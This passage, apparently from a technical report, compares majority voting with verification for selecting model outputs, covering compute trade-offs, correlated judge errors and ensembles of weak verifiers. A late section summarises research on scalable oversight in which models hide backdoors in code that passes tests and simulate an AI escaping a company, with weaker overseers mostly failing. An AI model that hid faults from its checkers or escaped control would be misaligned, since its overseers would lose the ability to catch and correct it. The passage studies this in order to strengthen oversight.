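Singhi and colleagues repeated their comparison with several models and sets of questions, counting every verification toward the compute budget. In the table, a "prompted" verifier is the generator itself, given instructions to check a solution but no extra training. QwQ-32B is a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers.

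| Generator | Questions | Verifier | Compute to match voting | Largest reported gain over voting | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | Fine-tuned | 8× | 3.8 points | 128× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | MATH | Fine-tuned | 64× | 5.4 points | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH | Prompted | 4× | 1.7 points | 64× |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AIME 2024 | Fine-tuned | 16× | Accuracy almost doubled | 256× |
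| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | Prompted | 4× | 2.5 points | 16× |
| Llama-3.3-70B | GPQA | Prompted | Not given | 2.5 points | 256× |

With the smaller Llama model on MATH, voting levelled off at around 128 candidates. Eight times that is roughly a thousand solutions' worth of compute for one problem. The largest setup in the experiment, 256 candidates with 32 verifications each, used 16,640 units of compute, or 130 times as much as 128 votes. Few teams would use that much compute to gain 3.8 points on high-school mathematics.

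Written verifications might be more useful for harder questions. On the most difficult level of MATH, verification at high budgets improved on voting by up to 30% in relative terms, much more than on the easiest level. Voting can only return the most common answer, which is often wrong on a hard problem, while verification can pick out a correct answer that only a few candidates reached.

The sizes of these gains are uncertain because the test sets were small. Singhi and colleagues used 128 problems from MATH and 64 from GPQA, and each year's AIME has 30. A gain of 3.8 points on MATH is about five problems, and a gain of 2.5 points on AIME is less than one. Averaging over many random draws of candidates reduces the noise from sampling candidates, but not the noise from the choice of problems. There is stronger evidence that voting is better at low budgets and verification at high ones, since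 this held in all six settings.

The verifier's quality greatly affected how much compute was needed. On MATH, the prompted 8-billion-parameter model needed up to 16 times as much compute as the fine-tuned one to reach the same accuracy. To make the training data, the researchers sampled four solutions to each of 7,500 problems and had GPT-4o write four verifications of each solution with the reference solution in view. The formula for *C* doesn't count these verifications, which numbered 120,000 before filtering. A team with many similar problems could soon make up for this extra compute, but it would need reference solutions, which open-ended work doesn't have.

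### How quickly to add candidates and verifications

A team that decides to verify must still choose between generating more candidates and verifying each one more times. If a verification uses twice as much compute as a candidate (λ = 2), a budget of 1,040 units covers 16 candidates with 32 verifications each, 61 with 8, or 208 with 2. The pipeline may fail because it has too few candidates to include a correct one, or too few verifications to identify it.

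Singhi and colleagues looked for the best split at each budget, using up to 128 candidates and 128 verifications per candidate. For each fixed number of candidates, they measured accuracy as verifications increased, plotted it against *C*, and smoothed the curve. At any budget, the highest of these curves shows the best number of candidates. They found the best number of verifications in the same way, with the roles reversed, and then fitted a power law to each series of best values. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, the results were

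*S* ∝ *C*^0.57 and *V* ∝ *C*^0.39

With ten times the compute, the best arrangement has about 3.7 times as many candidates (*S*) and 2.5 times as many verifications of each (*V*). *S* and *V* each grow as a power of the compute budget, and when *V* is large, the compute used is nearly proportional to *S* × *V*, so the two exponents have to add up to about 1. The exponents for *S* and *V* were 0.75 and 0.32 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.69 and 0.43 for Llama-3.3-70B. Candidates grew faster than verifications in all three cases, but the recommended growth in candidates for a tenfold increase in compute ranged from 3.7 times to 5.6 times.

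These exponents describe growth but don't give a starting point. A team that knows its best split at one budget could use them to guess the split at a larger one, if its verifier resembles those in the study. A more accurate verifier needs fewer verifications to begin with. A discriminative verifier normally gives a candidate the same score every time, so increasing *V* would add nothing. All three fits come from MATH and from models released in 2024, with solutions limited to 1,024 tokens. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* used an adapted version of the rule as a planning baseline and found it nearly optimal in some settings and poor in others.

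### The case for heavy verification

*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) tested a budget at the high end of the range. For each question, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 candidates and checked each one up to 50 times. In a variant, Gemini 1.5 Pro still wrote the candidates, but Gemini 1.5 Flash, which costs nearly 20 times less to run, checked them. The mathematics and reasoning sections of the LiveBench benchmark include competition problems and logic puzzles.

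| Correct answers | One candidate | Vote over 200 | Vote over 1,000 | Checks by Pro | Checks by Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one paper (15 questions) | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 460 | 467 | 456 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 120 | 135 | 119 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 73 | 97 | 84 |

On one AIME problem, voting would have chosen the wrong answer, because 124 of 200 candidates answered 1 and only one gave the correct answer, 601. The written verifications gave the correct candidate an average score of 0.98, while the best-scoring wrong answer got 0.76. More votes would not have helped, because voting converges on the model's most common answer. On this AIME exam, a vote over 10,000 candidates was no more accurate than a vote over 50.

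The full procedure on an AIME question takes about 130 million tokens of checking and costs around $650. At the limit of 8,192 tokens per solution, the same tokens would have produced more than 15,000 extra candidates, but these would not have helped voting. These results come from budgets far past the point where voting levels off, where extra votes are no real alternative to verification, so they don't conflict with those of Singhi and colleagues.

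The variant with Flash is a more useful comparison for most teams. On every set except AIME, Zhao and colleagues first checked each candidate ten times and dropped those that scored below 0.2. They also kept at most 15 candidates with the same final answer. These steps cut the tokens by about 70%, and using Flash for the checks lowered the cost per question to about $12, roughly that of a vote over 500 Pro candidates. At that cost, verification solved about ten more of the 140 reasoning questions than voting, did about as well on LiveBench Math, and did slightly worse on MATH. Each score is from a single run, so only the gain on reasoning looks large enough to rely on.

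Much of the benefit on the two larger mathematics sets came from a final step in which the model compared the three best candidates in pairs, 100 times per pair, when they had nearly equal scores but different answers. Without this step, verification produced 457 correct answers on MATH, three fewer than the vote, and 125 on LiveBench Math, compared with 135 when the step was included. Comparing two solutions shows where they diverge, and therefore where to look for an error.

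Zhao and colleagues also found that selection became more accurate as the number of candidates grew, even with the number of checks per candidate fixed. They measured this only on questions where at least one candidate was correct, so the rise doesn't come from better coverage. They attribute it to larger pools being more likely to contain a correct solution that is also clearly argued, and therefore easier to verify. Reward overoptimisation has the opposite effect, because a larger pool is also more likely to contain a wrong answer with an exceptionally high score. Which effect is stronger depends on how reliable the verifier's highest scores are.

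### Adding cheap scores to a vote

A pipeline can also combine voting with verification. In Montgomery and colleagues' experiments, adjusting the vote with the small discriminative verifier's scores did better than voting alone on all four benchmarks, while letting the verifier pick the answer by itself did worse than voting on three of them.

The simpler of the two methods they tested adds up the scores of all the candidates that share a final answer and returns the answer with the highest total. The other, called pessimistic verification, takes the average score of those candidates and subtracts a penalty for having few of them:

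average score − 0.5 × ln *N* / (*n* + 1)

Here *N* is the total number of candidates and *n* is the number with this answer. With 32 candidates, the penalty is 0.87 for an answer that appears once and 0.11 for one that appears 15 times. A single wrong solution with a very high score therefore rarely wins.

With 32 candidates, pessimistic verification was more accurate than voting on four benchmarks: 69.1% versus 66.6% on AIME 2025, 85.5% versus 83.4% on AIME 2024, 65.6% versus 63.5% on GPQA, and 67.8% versus 67.0% on LiveBench Math. It used 2% more compute than voting. Singhi and colleagues needed 16 to 256 times the compute of voting for several gains of similar size, although the models and questions differ.

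But the penalty also removes rare correct answers. In the AIME problem where only one of 200 candidates was correct, the penalty would have been 1.32, more than the candidate's score of 0.98. A team that expects its generator to be right only once in hundreds of attempts needs a verifier reliable enough to overrule the vote.

Montgomery and colleagues then compared their method with Heimdall, a generative verifier trained from the same 32-billion-parameter model as the generator. They combined Heimdall's verdicts with the vote in the same way, so the comparison is between scores that take little compute and written verifications. On AIME 2025, the scores led by 6.1 points at 5 × 10^15 FLOPs, enough for about 8 candidates, and by 2.5 points at twice that budget. Heimdall worked best with two verifications per candidate and moved ahead at about 2.2 × 10^16 FLOPs. That budget is enough to generate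 and score 35 candidates, or to generate 8 or 9 and have Heimdall check each one twice.

This crossover comes much earlier than the one in the MATH experiment, which occurred at about a thousand solutions. This is probably because Heimdall is a reasoning model trained to verify, so two of its verifications are enough, while Singhi and colleagues usually needed at least 32. If so, better verifiers will keep lowering the budget at which written verification becomes worthwhile.

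At equal latency, the low-compute scores led by as much as 15.3 points, with a limit of 13.8 minutes on one H100 chip. By the study's own timings, that is just enough time to write one candidate and have Heimdall check it twice, and checking a lone candidate can't improve the answer. In the same time, the chip can write and score 16 candidates. At 15.7 minutes, Heimdall has time to check four candidates, and the lead falls to 2.8 points. The low-compute scores stayed ahead up to 22.5 minutes.

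### When there are no answers to count

A pipeline can't take a vote on proofs, essays or most programs, so a second candidate adds nothing without verification, because there is no reason to prefer it to the first. The budgets at which verification overtakes voting therefore don't apply to this kind of work. The question of how to split compute between *S* and *V* still applies, because the exponents came from pipelines that chose candidates by verification scores alone, but nobody has shown that the same exponents hold for proofs or essays.

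Voting also doesn't check the reasoning behind an answer. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, note that models often reach correct answers through circular arguments or invented theorems. A team that wants its supervision signal to reward sound reasoning therefore needs verification even on questions where it could take a vote. Shao and colleagues used large numbers of verifications to label difficult proofs without human annotators, and trained their verifier on those labels.

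When the choice between candidates depends only on verification, the format of that verification matters a great deal. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) had models choose among their own programs, either by scoring each one separately from 1 to 10 or by rating two at a time. The pairwise method spends most of its calls on programs that have done similarly in earlier comparisons. With 64 model calls per problem in total, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved about 33% of programming problems with separate scores and 45% with pairs. The paper's settings imply that the 64 calls covered 32 programs with one check each in the first case, and 16 programs with 48 comparisons in the second.

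Scoring programs separately often failed because the scores were too high. On one problem, the model gave the top score to 12 of its 16 programs, although only four were correct. Comparing programs in pairs forces the model to choose between them even when both look fine. The model also has to read both programs, so 64 comparison calls use somewhat more compute than 64 calls that each score one program.

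Comparing every pair of candidates takes a lot of compute. For 16 proofs, it takes 120 comparisons, while a knockout tournament takes 15. Scoring each proof separately takes 16 calls times the number of scores per proof. Mahdavi and colleagues found that comparing every pair is more accurate than a knockout, but that combining tournaments with repeated scores gave the most accuracy for the compute used.

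The evidence on proofs is thin, though. One of the two test sets for choosing proofs had 29 problems with 16 proofs each, and only 14 of those problems had any correct proof. The labels can also be wrong, since human graders were right an estimated 90.4% of the time in a larger collection of proofs. A crude rule that mostly marked a proof wrong if the problem mentioned a triangle, and right if the text contained a certain divider, agreed with that collection's labels 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1 did. A judge could therefore score well on such a set by picking up on style, which would make extra compute spent on that judge look more useful than it is.

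The choice of checker also matters. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) reports that a model approves its own derivations about ten times as often as an independent checker does. The next section covers this problem.

### More attempts or longer ones

An agent that operates a computer can also use extra compute to take more steps in a single attempt. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested the trade-off between more workers and more steps on OSWorld, a set of everyday desktop tasks such as editing documents and changing settings. They defined the budget as the number of workers multiplied by the number of steps each could take. Each worker attempted the whole task separately, and a judge picked one of the attempts.

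A single agent did best at the smallest budgets, because dividing the steps left each worker with too few to finish. With 200 steps in total, four workers did 4.25 points better than a single agent, although it is unclear from the paper whether that agent had 200 steps or 100. The largest gain, 6.38 points, came from ten workers with 1,000 steps between them.

This budget counts the steps workers are allowed, not the compute they use. With a limit of 100 steps, the agent made about 35 model calls per task on average, so it usually stopped well before the limit. Raising a single agent's limit to 1,000 steps would probably add little compute, while ten workers with 100 steps each use about ten times as much as one. The 6.38-point gain was therefore not achieved at equal compute. The comparison does show that raising the step limit soon stops helping. On a similar set of Windows tasks, doubling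 a single agent's limit from 50 to 100 steps raised its success rate only from 49.0% to 50.2%, while three workers with 50 steps each reached 54.1%.

Checking cost much less than the attempts themselves. One attempt cost $0.72. A model's short account of what each action had changed on the screen cost $0.11, and judging ten of these accounts together cost $0.03. If the $0.11 applies to each attempt, checking ten attempts made up about 14% of the total cost. A written check would then cost about 0.15 times as much as an attempt, compared with twice as much as a solution in the MATH experiment. A team working with agents can therefore afford to check every attempt.

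As with programs, the judge did far better when it compared attempts than when it scored each one separately. With GPT-5 Mini as the agent, a single attempt succeeded 49.8% of the time. Choosing among ten attempts by their separate scores raised this to 50.4%, while comparing the accounts of all ten at once raised it to 60.2%. With the full GPT-5, 159 tasks had both successful and failed attempts, and the judge picked a successful one on 78.4% of them according to the benchmark's scripts. Those scripts accept only one way of doing each task, and the figure rose to 92.8% after people reviewed the disputed cases.

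Running ten attempts also requires ten identical copies of the starting state. Virtual machines make this easy, but attempts that send email or change files in shared online storage can still interfere with one another. On such tasks, a team may have to put its extra compute into one careful attempt.

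## Is it better to check more often or to use a stronger checker?

Repeating a check helps when the checker's mistakes vary from one run to the next. If the checker accepts a wrong answer almost every time, extra runs use more compute and mostly produce the same wrong verdict, so the team needs a stronger checker or a different kind of checker. Language-model judges often make consistent mistakes, and different judges tend to make them on the same answers.

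### Why repeated checks share mistakes

Repeating a check can reduce false positives much more for one checker than for another with the same false positive rate. Suppose two checkers each accept 30% of wrong candidates in a single check. If the first has an independent 30% chance of accepting any wrong candidate on each check, a majority vote over nine checks accepts about 10% of them. If the second always accepts the same 30% of wrong candidates and always rejects the rest, a majority vote over nine checks still accepts 30%.

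*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* represents this difference by giving each candidate its own probability *q* of passing a check. As the number of checks grows, a majority vote accepts every candidate with *q* above one half and rejects those with *q* below it. Repeating the check therefore yields the verdict the checker gives most often for that candidate, even when that verdict is wrong.

Using several different judges helps less than their number suggests. A standard formula converts *k* judges, whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

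*k*_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or 2.56, independent ones. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

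Variety among the judges helps somewhat. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models. By the formula, ten judges are equivalent to about 2.3 independent ones at a correlation of 0.37 and 3.2 at 0.24. The study's main panel of ten was equivalent to 3.51. Changing the model family or the prompt style did not remove the shared errors, possibly because some answers mislead almost any model.

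### When a majority of checks lowers accuracy

More checks can even make a pipeline worse by reducing *t*/*f*, the ratio of true to false positive rates on which its precision ceiling depends. Let *T*_k and *F*_k be the shares of correct and wrong candidates that a majority of *k* calls accepts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves that *k* calls lower the ceiling, compared with one call, exactly when

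*F*_k / *F*_1 > *T*_k / *T*_1

A majority vote lowers the ceiling only if it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. An increase in false acceptances alone isn't enough, as an invented example in the paper's appendix shows. The generator is right 40% of the time. Of its wrong candidates, 60% pass each check with a probability of 75%, and the rest with a probability of 5%, so a majority vote over many checks raises the false positive rate from 0.47 to 0.60. If 90% of correct candidates always pass and the others never do, voting can't raise the true positive rate, and the ceiling falls from 0.561 to 0.500. But if every correct candidate passes each check with a probability of 60%, a majority vote over enough checks accepts them all, and the ceiling rises from 0.460 to 0.526.

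The paper then applies the condition to verdicts from eight language-model judges on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each call went to one of the eight at random, so making nine calls is more like polling a panel than running one judge nine times. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, going from one call to nine raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 0.507 to 0.534 (a factor of 1.05) and for correct answers from 0.931 to 0.955 (a factor of 1.03). The ratio *t*/*f* therefore fell from 1.84 to 1.79. For a problem that the generator solves half the time, that would lower the ceiling from 0.647 to 0.641.

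A third of the 11,015 wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges. A majority vote over enough calls would accept all of these, so more calls to this panel could not bring the overall false positive rate much below one third, or raise *t*/*f* much above 3.

These rates combine easy and hard problems. When the ceiling was calculated separately for each problem, nine calls lowered it on 61% of problems, but the average ceiling stayed at about 0.72. The accuracy of the selected answers changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points, so the eight extra calls per candidate were wasted.

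On GPQA's science questions, the same judges benefited from repetition. With nine calls, the judges accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more correct ones. The gain in accuracy grew with the number of candidates, from 1.2 points with 4 to 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64, because false positives matter more in a larger pool.

Those gains come from comparisons with equal numbers of candidates, not equal compute. If a judge call takes as much compute as generating a candidate, each candidate uses 2 units with one call and 10 with nine, so the same budget covers a fifth as many candidates with nine calls. At equal budgets on GPQA, always using nine calls fell 3.84 points short of the best arrangement, and always using one fell 2.58 points short. On MATH-500, the shortfalls were 1.69 points with nine calls and 0.10 with one.

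A team can't reliably use a judge's average error rates to predict the benefit, because judges' accuracy varies with the difficulty of the question. With 64 candidates on GPQA, the actual gain was 4.8 points, but a forecast from average rates predicted 10.0. A forecast from a labelled sample of other questions, which kept each question's candidates and verdicts together, predicted 4.6.

### Changing only the checker

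*Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* reports an experiment that varied only the checker. Small models with 4 to 12 billion parameters wrote four solutions to each mathematics problem. If all four answers agreed, the pipeline returned that answer without a check. Otherwise, the checker read one solution for each distinct answer, without seeing the vote counts. It listed the facts and conditions that each solution relied on, marked whether they held, and labelled the solution sound or flawed. A fixed rule then picked the answer with the most votes among those whose solutions were labelled sound, or kept the majority answer if there were none.

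JEEBench consists of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each small model checked its own solutions in one condition, and gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model with 117 billion parameters, checked them in the other. In a later control, gpt-oss-120b received the same solutions but could reason freely before picking one or rejecting them all.

| Problems | Accuracy of a four-way vote | Change with self-check | Change with stronger checker | Change with stronger checker, free-form |
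|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.5% | −3.3 points | +5.0 points | +5.6 points |
| MATH-500 | 56.4% | −2.3 points | +5.9 points | +9.6 points |
| JEEBench | 24.0% | −2.2 points | +3.5 points | +12.7 points |

On MATH-500, the stronger checker corrected 59 wrong majority answers and replaced one correct answer with a wrong one. Self-checking corrected 28 answers and replaced 50 correct ones with wrong ones. Only the loss from self-checking on JEEBench was small enough to be plausibly due to chance.

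A likelihood-ratio test explains why the self-check did harm. The vote is evidence about which answer is right, so a verdict should overturn it only if the verdict is stronger evidence. The strength of a "sound" verdict is the probability that the checker gives it to a correct solution divided by the probability that it gives it to a wrong one, which is the same *t*/*f* that determines the precision ceiling.

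On a development set, answers with one, two and three of the four votes were right 9.7%, 51.1% and 77.8% of the time, or odds of about 0.11, 1.04 and 3.5. The verdict needs a likelihood ratio of at least 3.5/0.11, or about 32, to justify choosing a one-vote answer over a three-vote answer. Choosing a one-vote answer over a two-vote answer requires a ratio of about 9.7, and any ratio above 1 can settle a tie.

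The self-check's ratio was 1.6 on GSM8K and 1.3 on MATH-500, so it was only strong enough to break ties. For gpt-oss-120b, the ratios were 47.5, 11.8 and 48.9 on the three sets, enough to overturn a two-vote answer on any of them. It mostly changed ties or answers with two votes or fewer. The difference between 1.3 and 11.8 on MATH-500 problems is far larger than any gain from repetition with the eight-judge panel, whose ratio stayed near 1.8. However, the two experiments used different generators and kinds of check.

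The small models often found the right evidence but misread it. In one problem, the pay was $4 for each mowing after the first four. The self-check copied out that condition correctly, then approved a solution that counted pay for every mowing. Repeating the check would help only if the model sometimes interpreted the condition correctly.

Free-form judging was more accurate than the structured check on all three sets. It also increased the vote's token use by less: 21%, 49% and 69%, compared with 44%, 83% and 100%. The structured check often labelled every solution flawed, which left the majority answer in place. On JEEBench, it approved only 25% of correct solutions and made no choice on 109 of the 138 questions where the majority was wrong but another candidate was right. Allowing one flagged line changed nothing, because the overall verdicts were already too harsh. The researchers could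 not establish why. The structured check was more cautious, though. On MATH-500, it replaced one correct majority answer with a wrong one, while free-form judging did so five times.

The token counts don't reflect how much compute each model uses per token, but that matters little here. The checker, gpt-oss-120b, is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only part of its network, 5.1 billion parameters, for each token. A token from the checker therefore takes about as much compute as a token from the small models, although the checker needs much more memory.

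The experiment did not include an eight-way vote using similar compute. The fourth vote had added only 0.6 to 1.4 points, so four more would probably not match the free-form judge. The experiment also did not test gpt-oss-120b answering the original problems by itself, which is a more serious omission. If that model does better alone, a team should use it as the generator. Half the problems were altered versions, included only if gpt-oss-120b could solve them, but the structured check still gained 3.8, 6.7 and 2.8 points on the unaltered half. The checker differed from the small models in size, model family and reasoning training, and the results can't show which of these made it stronger.

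### Repeating a small reward model or running a large one

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) more directly compares running a reward model repeatedly with using a larger one. The paper's model, DeepSeek-GRM, writes its own criteria for judging a question, critiques each response against them, and scores the responses from 1 to 10. Each run can produce different criteria, and the pipeline adds up the scores from all the runs. The table shows how often several versions picked the better response on Reward Bench, a benchmark for reward models.

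| Reward model | Reinforcement learning | Runs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters | Yes | 1 | 86.0% |
| 27 billion parameters | Yes | 8 | 87.7% |
| 27 billion parameters | Yes | 32 | 88.5% |
| 27 billion parameters | No | 1 | 84.5% |
| 27 billion parameters | No | 8 | 85.3% |
| 236 billion parameters | No | 1 | 85.3% |
| 671 billion parameters | No | 1 | 88.4% |

With 32 runs, the small model matched a single run of the largest. Liu and colleagues conclude that running a model repeatedly can outperform using a larger one, but they did not compare the two at equal compute. The largest model, built on DeepSeek-V3, is also a mixture of experts and uses about 37 billion parameters for each token. If the critiques are equally long, 32 runs of the small model take about 23 times as much compute as one run of the largest. A team short of memory might still prefer the small model,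 because it is easier to host and its runs can happen in parallel.

The larger models were also trained differently, without reinforcement learning and on fewer sampled verdicts. Without reinforcement learning, running the small model eight times raised its accuracy by 0.8 points, while the largest model was 3.9 points better in a single run.

Filtering the runs worked better than adding more. Liu and colleagues trained a second, discriminative model to predict which critiques had led to correct scores, and counted only the half of the runs it rated highest. Eight runs with this filter reached 89.8%, a higher score than 32 runs reached without it.

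Running the checker repeatedly barely improved its accuracy on pairs in which one response was objectively right and the other wrong. On PPE Correctness, a benchmark of such pairs, the 27-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM scored 59.5% with one run and 60.4% with 32, where guessing would score 50%. On the programming pairs it stayed at about 50%. A discriminative reward model built from the same base model scored 66.7% on the whole benchmark in a single pass. When DeepSeek-GRM was given the correct answer for comparison, it scored 91.6% in a single run, so its errors came mostly from not knowing the answer, which more runs could not fix.

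### Combining different weak verifiers

A pipeline can also combine many kinds of verifier and give the better ones more weight. Weaver, from *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025), does this with 33 reward models and judges of up to 72 billion parameters. Their individual accuracy varied by as much as 37.5 points, so a plain average gives bad verifiers too much influence.

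Weaver estimates how reliable each verifier is from the pattern of agreement between them. It first turns every score into an acceptance or a rejection. If the verifiers' errors are independent for correct candidates and for wrong ones, the probability that verifiers *i* and *j* both accept a candidate is

*p* *t*_i *t*_j + (1 − *p*) *f*_i *f*_j

Here *p* is the share of correct candidates, which Weaver estimates from labels on 1% of the questions. The 33 verifiers form 528 pairs but have only 66 unknown error rates, so Weaver can search for the rates that best fit the observed agreement. The weakness of this approach is that it assumes verifiers make errors independently. Verifiers that make the same errors agree often, which can lead the method to overestimate their accuracy.

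The researchers tested Weaver on four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions, with 100 candidates per question from Llama 3.3 70B. Weaver's average accuracy across the four sets was 87.7%, close to the coverage of 91.9%. Majority voting reached 72.2%, and using a plain average of the scores from ten highly ranked reward models reached 69.1%. Having the generator verify its own answers reached 66.9%, slightly worse than the 68.4% from taking the first candidate.

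Saad-Falcon and colleagues also drew more scores from each verifier by varying the prompt or the sampling. This brought modest gains, but adding different verifiers worked better. Going from one verifier to 15 raised accuracy by up to 8.5 points over the best single verifier. The gains shrank as the number of verifiers grew, which the researchers attribute to biases that the verifiers share on hard questions.

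Saad-Falcon and colleagues report 72.1% on the hardest part of GPQA, a set of science questions. The later paper *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* also used Weaver's scores but reports the 43% mentioned earlier. The generators and question sets differed, but that may not explain so large a gap. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also describe fitting separate weights for easy and hard questions, sorted by the share of candidate answers that were correct. A deployed system would not know that share. The size of Weaver's advantage on hard questions therefore remains uncertain.

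With 100 candidates and all 33 of Weaver's verifiers, each question took 35.35 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10^18 operations). The researchers trained a single discriminative model with 400 million parameters to reproduce the verifiers' combined scores. Using that model reduced the total to 1.01 exaFLOPs per question, and checking added 0.57% to the compute used for generation. The small model kept 98.2% of Weaver's accuracy on held-out questions from the same set. A team with many similar tasks could run all 33 verifiers once to label training data and use the small model after that.

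### What makes a verifier stronger

Parameter count is a poor guide to a verifier's strength. In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) had many verifiers choose among the same 128 solutions to each MATH-500 problem. Their own verifier, trained from the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, reached 79.0% accuracy, compared with 55.4% for a discriminative reward model with 70 billion parameters and 51.8% for a general-purpose judge with 24 billion.

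The 4-billion-parameter verifier examines each solution twice, once forward from the problem's premises and once backward from the final answer. Each time it plans a series of steps to check and works through them, and it can run Python code for calculations. The untrained base model, checking each solution in a single pass, reached 72.4%. The trained two-way procedure reached 77.4% without Python and 79.0% with it. On questions from Gaokao 2023, the Chinese university entrance exam, the figures were 51.9%, 55.1% and 57.4%. The training and two-way procedure together produced most of the improvement, and running code added about two points.

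Tools may matter more when the verifier lacks facts. On questions that require information from several documents, a verifier with web search judged 66% of answers correctly, compared with 40% for the base model, although some of that difference comes from training.

The two-way check used 8,349 tokens per solution and the base model's check used 2,560. Three base-model checks would have used slightly less compute than one two-way check, but the comparison doesn't include them. Sampling the full two-way check several times and averaging the scores also raised accuracy, so even the better verifier's scores had some random error. Writing 8,349 tokens with a 4-billion-parameter model takes about as much compute as reading a 500-token solution with a 70-billion-parameter model, so the small verifier doesn't necessarily use more compute than a large discriminative one.

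Within one model family, larger versions did score higher. Without training, the 0.6-billion-parameter version reached 62.2% on MATH-500 and the 1.7-billion-parameter version reached 68.0%. Zhang and colleagues list the 4-billion-parameter version at 79.0%, but their trained verifier has the same score, so the gain from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters probably includes the effect of training.

### When the overseen model is stronger than the checker

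A stronger checker may not exist if the model being checked is already the strongest available. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how oversight success falls as the capability gap between the overseer and the model it checks grows, in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They set language models against each other in four games. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a program that still passes its tests, and an overseer tries to find it. In Debate, two models argue opposite sides and a judge picks one. Mafia is a party game about finding a hidden opponent, and Wargames simulates an AI system's attempt to escape from a company.

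They gave each model two chess-style Elo ratings, one as overseer and one as opponent. An overseer rated *D* points below its opponent wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(*D*/400)). They then fitted lines relating these ratings to each model's general ability, as measured by votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares models' responses.

For an overseer 400 points behind in general ability, the fitted lines imply a success rate of 9.4% in Wargames, 10.0% in Backdoor Code, 13.5% in Mafia and 51.7% in Debate. The Debate rate is barely above the 50% a judge would get by choosing at random. These estimates allow for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model vets a slightly stronger one, which then vets the next. Every step has to succeed, so the calculation multiplies the steps' success rates and uses the number of steps that gives the highest overall rate.

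The benefit of a stronger overseer varied between games. In Debate, judges did better as their general ability rose, while debaters' ratings stayed flat. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the attackers more than the overseers. Engels and colleagues found that stronger attackers produced more working backdoors, but these were no harder to detect. In all four games, the models were following instructions to deceive or to oversee, and the researchers note that real attacks could be more complex.

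The study did not test repeated checks. Repeating a check would raise these success rates only if the overseer's failures varied between runs. Training a model against a particular checker rewards outputs whose flaws that checker consistently misses, and running the same check again would miss them too.

### Measuring noise and shared error

A team can find out whether repetition will help by running its checker several times on a sample of labelled outputs and recording how often it accepts each one. If a wrong output passes in only a minority of runs, the error is noise, and a majority vote will usually reject the output. If it passes in most runs, the error is consistent, and a majority vote will let the output through more often than a single check would. For a panel, the team can treat each judge as one run to see how many errors the judges share.

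The same records show the limit of what repetition can achieve. As the number of runs grows, the *t*/*f* of a majority vote approaches the share of correct outputs that pass more than half the time divided by the share of wrong outputs that do. If a stronger checker has a higher ratio than this in a single run, a large majority vote of the weaker one cannot match its precision ceiling. If the stronger checker's ratio is lower, repeating the weaker one may be the better use of compute, depending on how many runs it takes and how many candidates the team gives up to make room for them.

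Without labels, disagreement between runs reveals noise, but agreement doesn't rule out shared error. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the judges were either all right or all wrong on 341 items, and they were all wrong on 15% of those. For essays or research plans, a team that sends only disputed outputs to experts would miss such errors, so it should also have experts grade a random sample of the outputs on which every check agreed.

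## When does a critique improve the judge's verdict?

A critique helps when it points to a specific fault that is easier for the judge to check than to find. In one experiment from 2026, a single critique from a stronger model roughly halved the judge's errors in three pairs of models and made little difference in two others. Further rounds of argument used more compute and hardly changed the verdicts.

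### A claim that is easy to check

A critique gives a judge the location and nature of a supposed fault, while a second verdict indicates only that something may be wrong with the answer. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the simple example of a model that adds 505,579 and 900,050 and answers 1,505,629. The critique is that the sixth digit from the right should be 4, and a judge can confirm that by adding one column. Another of the paper's tasks is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause of a logical formula. The critique identifies one clause that the values don't satisfy, so the judge has to check only that clause.

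The shortcut works better for rejecting answers than for accepting them. One unsatisfied clause proves an answer wrong, but to be sure an answer is right, a judge still has to check every clause. We should therefore expect critiques mainly to lower a judge's false positive rate.

Saunders and colleagues tested whether critiques help people find faults in short summaries. Each summary covered one topic from a longer passage, and a fine-tuned language model wrote the critiques. Evaluators who saw the critiques found about 50% more faults than those who didn't. Some of the summaries were deliberately misleading, and evaluators with critiques found the planted fault in these 50% more often.

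The researchers also compared how well models detect that an answer is flawed with how well they describe the flaw. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but there was no clear sign that their ability to describe flaws was catching up with their ability to detect them. A model may therefore rate a summary as flawed but fail to name the flaw, which is a reason to give the judge both the rating and the critique.

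### Missed faults and false alarms

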